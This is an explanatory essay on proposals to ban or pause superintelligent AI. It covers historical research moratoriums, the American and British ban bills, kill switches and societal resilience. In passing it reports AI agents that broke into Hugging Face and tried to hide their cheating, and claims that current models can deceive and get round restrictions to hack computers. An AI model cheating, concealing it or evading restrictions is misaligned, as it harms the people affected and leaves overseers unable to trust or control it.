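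An invented example shows why it matters whether a weapon or the defence against it comes first. Suppose the weapon will arrive in ten years and the defence in fifteen, and the world runs a 4% risk of catastrophe in each of the five years between, or about 18% in total. Delaying the weapon by two years and finishing the defence three years sooner would remove the gap. The faster defence alone would shorten the gap to two years and cut the risk to about 8%. One country can fund the defence by itself, without a treaty or inspectors. Slowing the weapon involves the same difficulties as a ban, but even partial success helps.

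Nielsen, a physicist, thought Bostrom had dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be worthwhile, just as house locks are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. Opponents of nuclear power did not stop it altogether, but they raised its costs so much that engineers probably left some kinds of reactor unexplored. The profit in a technology therefore depends partly on how the public treats it. Nielsen also pointed to ASML, whose lead in chip-making machines might take rivals well over a decade to match. Bostrom was writing about technologies that need no large factories, so his argument does not show that a ban on training leading AI models is hopeless as long as they require advanced chips and huge data centres.

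The other criticism is harder to answer, because people disagree about which technologies are protective. A country that feels safe behind a missile shield may be readier to strike first, and an army that has vaccinated its own side could use the disease against the other. Bostrom listed surveillance among the protective technologies, whereas Nielsen expected it to increase risk by default. In 2002 Bostrom also listed superintelligence, which he wanted early because it might help the world manage nanotechnology. A government that took his advice then would have hastened the technology that campaigners now want to ban. Nielsen suggested regularly getting independent judgements of each line of work from varied sources.

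### The recombinant DNA pause

Moratoriums have a longer record, most of it in biology. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, and some feared this might create bacteria that carried cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until they understood the risks. No government ordered the pause and no inspectors checked it, but there is no record of anyone breaking it.

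The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, an idea much like Kurzweil's later limit on nanomachines. They also agreed not to do a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

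In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these precautions into guidelines for the scientists it funded. It began to relax them within a few years, as experience made the dangers look smaller. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) credits the guidelines with establishing the safety framework for much of today's research, and proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biological hazards but has lighter requirements for low-risk work.

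The circumstances of 1974 were unusually favourable to a pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people asking for restraint were the ones who wanted to do them. No company yet earned money from the work, and a seven-month delay ended nobody's career. But the pause covered only research that other scientists could see. The Soviet military was building up its secret biological weapons programme at the time, and a letter in an American journal could not have stopped it.

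### Pauses on dangerous pathogens

Later pauses concerned experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, often called gain-of-function research. Scientists do such work partly to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic, but an altered virus could start one if it escaped. In 2011 two teams, one Dutch and one American, revealed that they had changed H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop this work for 60 days. They waited a year while governments discussed safety rules, then resumed the work in countries that had agreed on rules.

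In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at American government laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted about 20 projects, though roughly half later won exemptions. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals. The pause applied only to federally funded work, so researchers with other funding could carry on. Whether it covered an experiment depended on what a scientist could reasonably expect the experiment to do. Politicians and scientists still argue about whether the pause should have stopped American-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan, China.

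President Trump ordered another halt in 2025, and a policy of July 2026 made much of it lasting. Under the new rules, described in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the government will not fund seven kinds of research, including work that helps a pathogen spread or evade the immune system, the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus, and mirror life. An independent board, instead of the funding agencies, will judge doubtful projects. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for five years. The policy also tightens control over work with foreign laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The government cannot extend the rules to privately funded research without Congress.

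Some scientists who wanted tighter rules dislike how vaguely these rules are worded. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long advocated stricter oversight, thought the policy might prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought its purpose was to frighten people away from all research on infectious disease. All 40 projects halted in 2025 will stay on hold. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, Martonicz (2026) reports experts' fears that the restrictions will leave countries less ready for the next outbreak.

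The pauses that began in 1974, 2012 and 2014 ended when scientists or officials wrote new rules, which was within their power. Nobody had to prove that the research was safe. If governments paused AI until researchers could prove that superintelligence was controllable, the pause might never end, and companies would fight it as they would a ban. A pause with a fixed end date is easier to accept, but states that know when it will end have less reason to comply. Chips and ideas would also accumulate during the pause. If the computing power available for one training run doubled every year, then after a three-year pause developers could do a run eight times as large as was possible before it.

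### The American and British bills

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, ten times the main limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. As in the biological cases, the government could meet this condition if it wanted to, but a president who disliked the pause could end it early by rushing out weak rules, and one who supported it could prolong it by leaving posts unfilled.

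In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals who break the law, and compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The British bill, which ControlAI drafted and Alex Sobel introduced, is harsher: it allows life imprisonment, and a company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. It also binds the Crown, so it would forbid a secret government project as well as a private one.

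Supporters of both bills argue that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. Sanders said it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders make their products more advanced if they admit that they are losing control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that his announcement cited the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating. Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrain. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quoted Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

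Both sponsors present their bills as narrow. Casar said he was excited about medical breakthroughs from AI and that his bill would not pause every system. Pinsent Masons reported that Sobel also expected AI to bring vast benefits and wanted to treat superintelligence as something different. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI praised the American sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

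### Would the bills ban today's AI?

The American sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. In Britain, Sobel has used two definitions, the second of which comes from a separate proposal for emergency powers, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| American sponsors' summary | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, or that could disempower humanity |
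| American bill | AI that exceeds people in most fields or tasks, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
| British bill | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat, evade or subvert the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
| British amendment | AI that can by itself compromise national security, escape human oversight and upset international stability |

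All four definitions depend on what a system can do, which nobody can measure until the system exists. A ban on finished superintelligence alone might therefore come too late. Both bills deal with this by restricting earlier signs of danger, which they call precursors, and most of the dispute is about those.

The American bill lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. The traits include the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Del Schlangen pointed out in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that the bill's sponsors had said today's models can automate research and get round restrictions to hack into computers. If they are right, the bill would outlaw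 systems that companies already sell. The criminal penalties would apply to people who broke the law recklessly as well as those who did so on purpose.

Supporters could fairly reply that the danger begins with models that can speed up AI research, so a useful ban has to cover them. But covering them would mean giving up products that people already use. The bill would then lose its main advantage over a broad ban, and governments would have the same reasons to refuse it.

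The British draft is more lenient towards existing systems because it mainly targets improvement. Developers would commit a crime if they risked bringing superintelligence closer by deliberately or recklessly making a model materially better at hacking, manipulating people into causing harm, acquiring money, or developing dangerous technology. But training that makes a model a better programmer will usually make it a better hacker too. The draft requires developers to watch for such side effects, and a strict court might leave them little room to improve a general-purpose model.

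Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI, and hoped some Republicans might support it. It would ban one activity instead of six traits, but Schlangen noted that the existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. AI already does part of the research at leading companies, so the new bill would have to specify how much human involvement is enough.

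A law can avoid these arguments by restricting something easier to recognise. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safety legislation (U.S. Congress, 2026). Anyone can see whether a company is building a data centre, but the bill would block harmless projects and leave every existing chip running.

### A national ban before a treaty

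A country that passes a ban alone stops only its own developers. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets its safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it does not address competition from China, whose leading company might catch up within about six months of an American halt. In the week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

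Both bills would order their governments to seek a treaty, though neither could make another country agree to one. The American bill would make it national policy to pursue agreements and to use tools such as export controls. The British bill would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition with inspection and enforcement, and to hold a ministerial meeting at least every six months.

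Acting first can still help, because a government needs domestic law to keep its side of a treaty, and a state that has already stopped gives a nervous rival some reason to trust it. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and renounced biological weapons before the 1972 convention banned them. It lost little by going first either time. If stopping alone would put a country at a disadvantage, it can pass a law that takes effect only when its main rivals pass one too, much as the Montreal Protocol took effect only after enough countries had ratified it. The American pause would instead start at once, and the British ban would start three months after the bill became law.

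A national rule can also spread without a treaty. In a House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker compared superintelligence with human embryo research. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed banning experiments on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. Scientists could not yet keep embryos alive for nearly that long, so the limit did not restrict their work. Britain made it law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. Researchers did not come close to the limit until 2016. Five years later, the main international society of stem cell scientists no longer opposed research beyond it in every case. The rule shows the advantage of acting early, but it was easy to check because the limit was a fixed number of days.

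British law would have a limited effect on AI because few companies train leading models in Britain. The draft covers only activities carried out at least partly in the country, so a company could escape it by moving its staff and computers abroad. Britain may have more influence by hosting negotiations. Stan reported that the MPs who supported Sobel's bill asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was considering narrower measures against threats to national security.

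Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argued that every government should be able to agree to a ban in principle, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. This is the assurance problem again. The conclusion follows only for leaders who accept that control is impossible, and Trump evidently expects whoever wins the race to stay in control of the technology.

### Preparing to stop later

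A government that does not want to stop AI development now can prepare to do so later. Sobel's amendment would give British ministers a "kill switch", a power to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency. His longer bill would similarly let ministers order a developer to halt for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no law, and would require officials to rehearse their emergency plans every six months. Barnett's technical precautions, such as chips that report their location, serve the same purpose.

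Preparation avoids the sceptic's first objection because it takes nothing from anyone until an emergency arises. In the earlier example, a ten-year halt was worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe was above 0.8%. If preparation costs a tenth as much and a clear warning comes in time in 30% of cases, preparation is worthwhile above about 0.27%, leaving aside the cost of the halt that would follow a warning. A minister who puts the chance at 0.5% should then reject the ten-year halt but pay for the preparation. If a warning comes in time in only 5% of cases, the threshold for preparation rises to 1.6%, and the same minister should reject both.

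So the plan depends on people recognising a warning and acting on it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning. The break-ins of 2026 did not change the American government's position, which suggests that leaders might also hesitate to use a kill switch, especially once hospitals and banks relied on the systems it would turn off. A British switch also could not shut down a data centre in Texas. To stop AI everywhere, governments would still need an agreement, although they could negotiate one faster if each already had the legal powers and equipment to carry it out.

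### Making society harder to hurt

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on helping society withstand AI's harms. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive more slowly, at the pace at which people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. On this view, institutions have some time to adapt. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

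Resilience avoids more of the sceptic's objections than any ban can. It doesn't require any country to give up a technology or trust its rivals. Violations of a ban also matter less, because a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whether the attacker used a legal model, a stolen one or one built in a secret laboratory.

Preparing for emergencies has its own free-rider problem, though. Mengesha (2026) argued in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what to do when it fails. Particular companies bear the cost of preparing while the benefit spreads across society, so each has reason to leave the work to others. Mengesha proposed a public register in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would record in advance how they would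 respond to particular emergencies. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. A national government can impose such rules at home much more easily than it can impose a ban abroad.

Resilience is most useful against disasters that a society can survive and learn from, such as a cyberattack on a power grid. If one escaped system could kill everyone, recovery would be impossible, so people who expect that outcome will want a ban as well. The two can be combined. As a hypothetical example, if a ban halved the number of serious incidents and resilience halved the share that became catastrophes, the number of catastrophes would fall by three-quarters.
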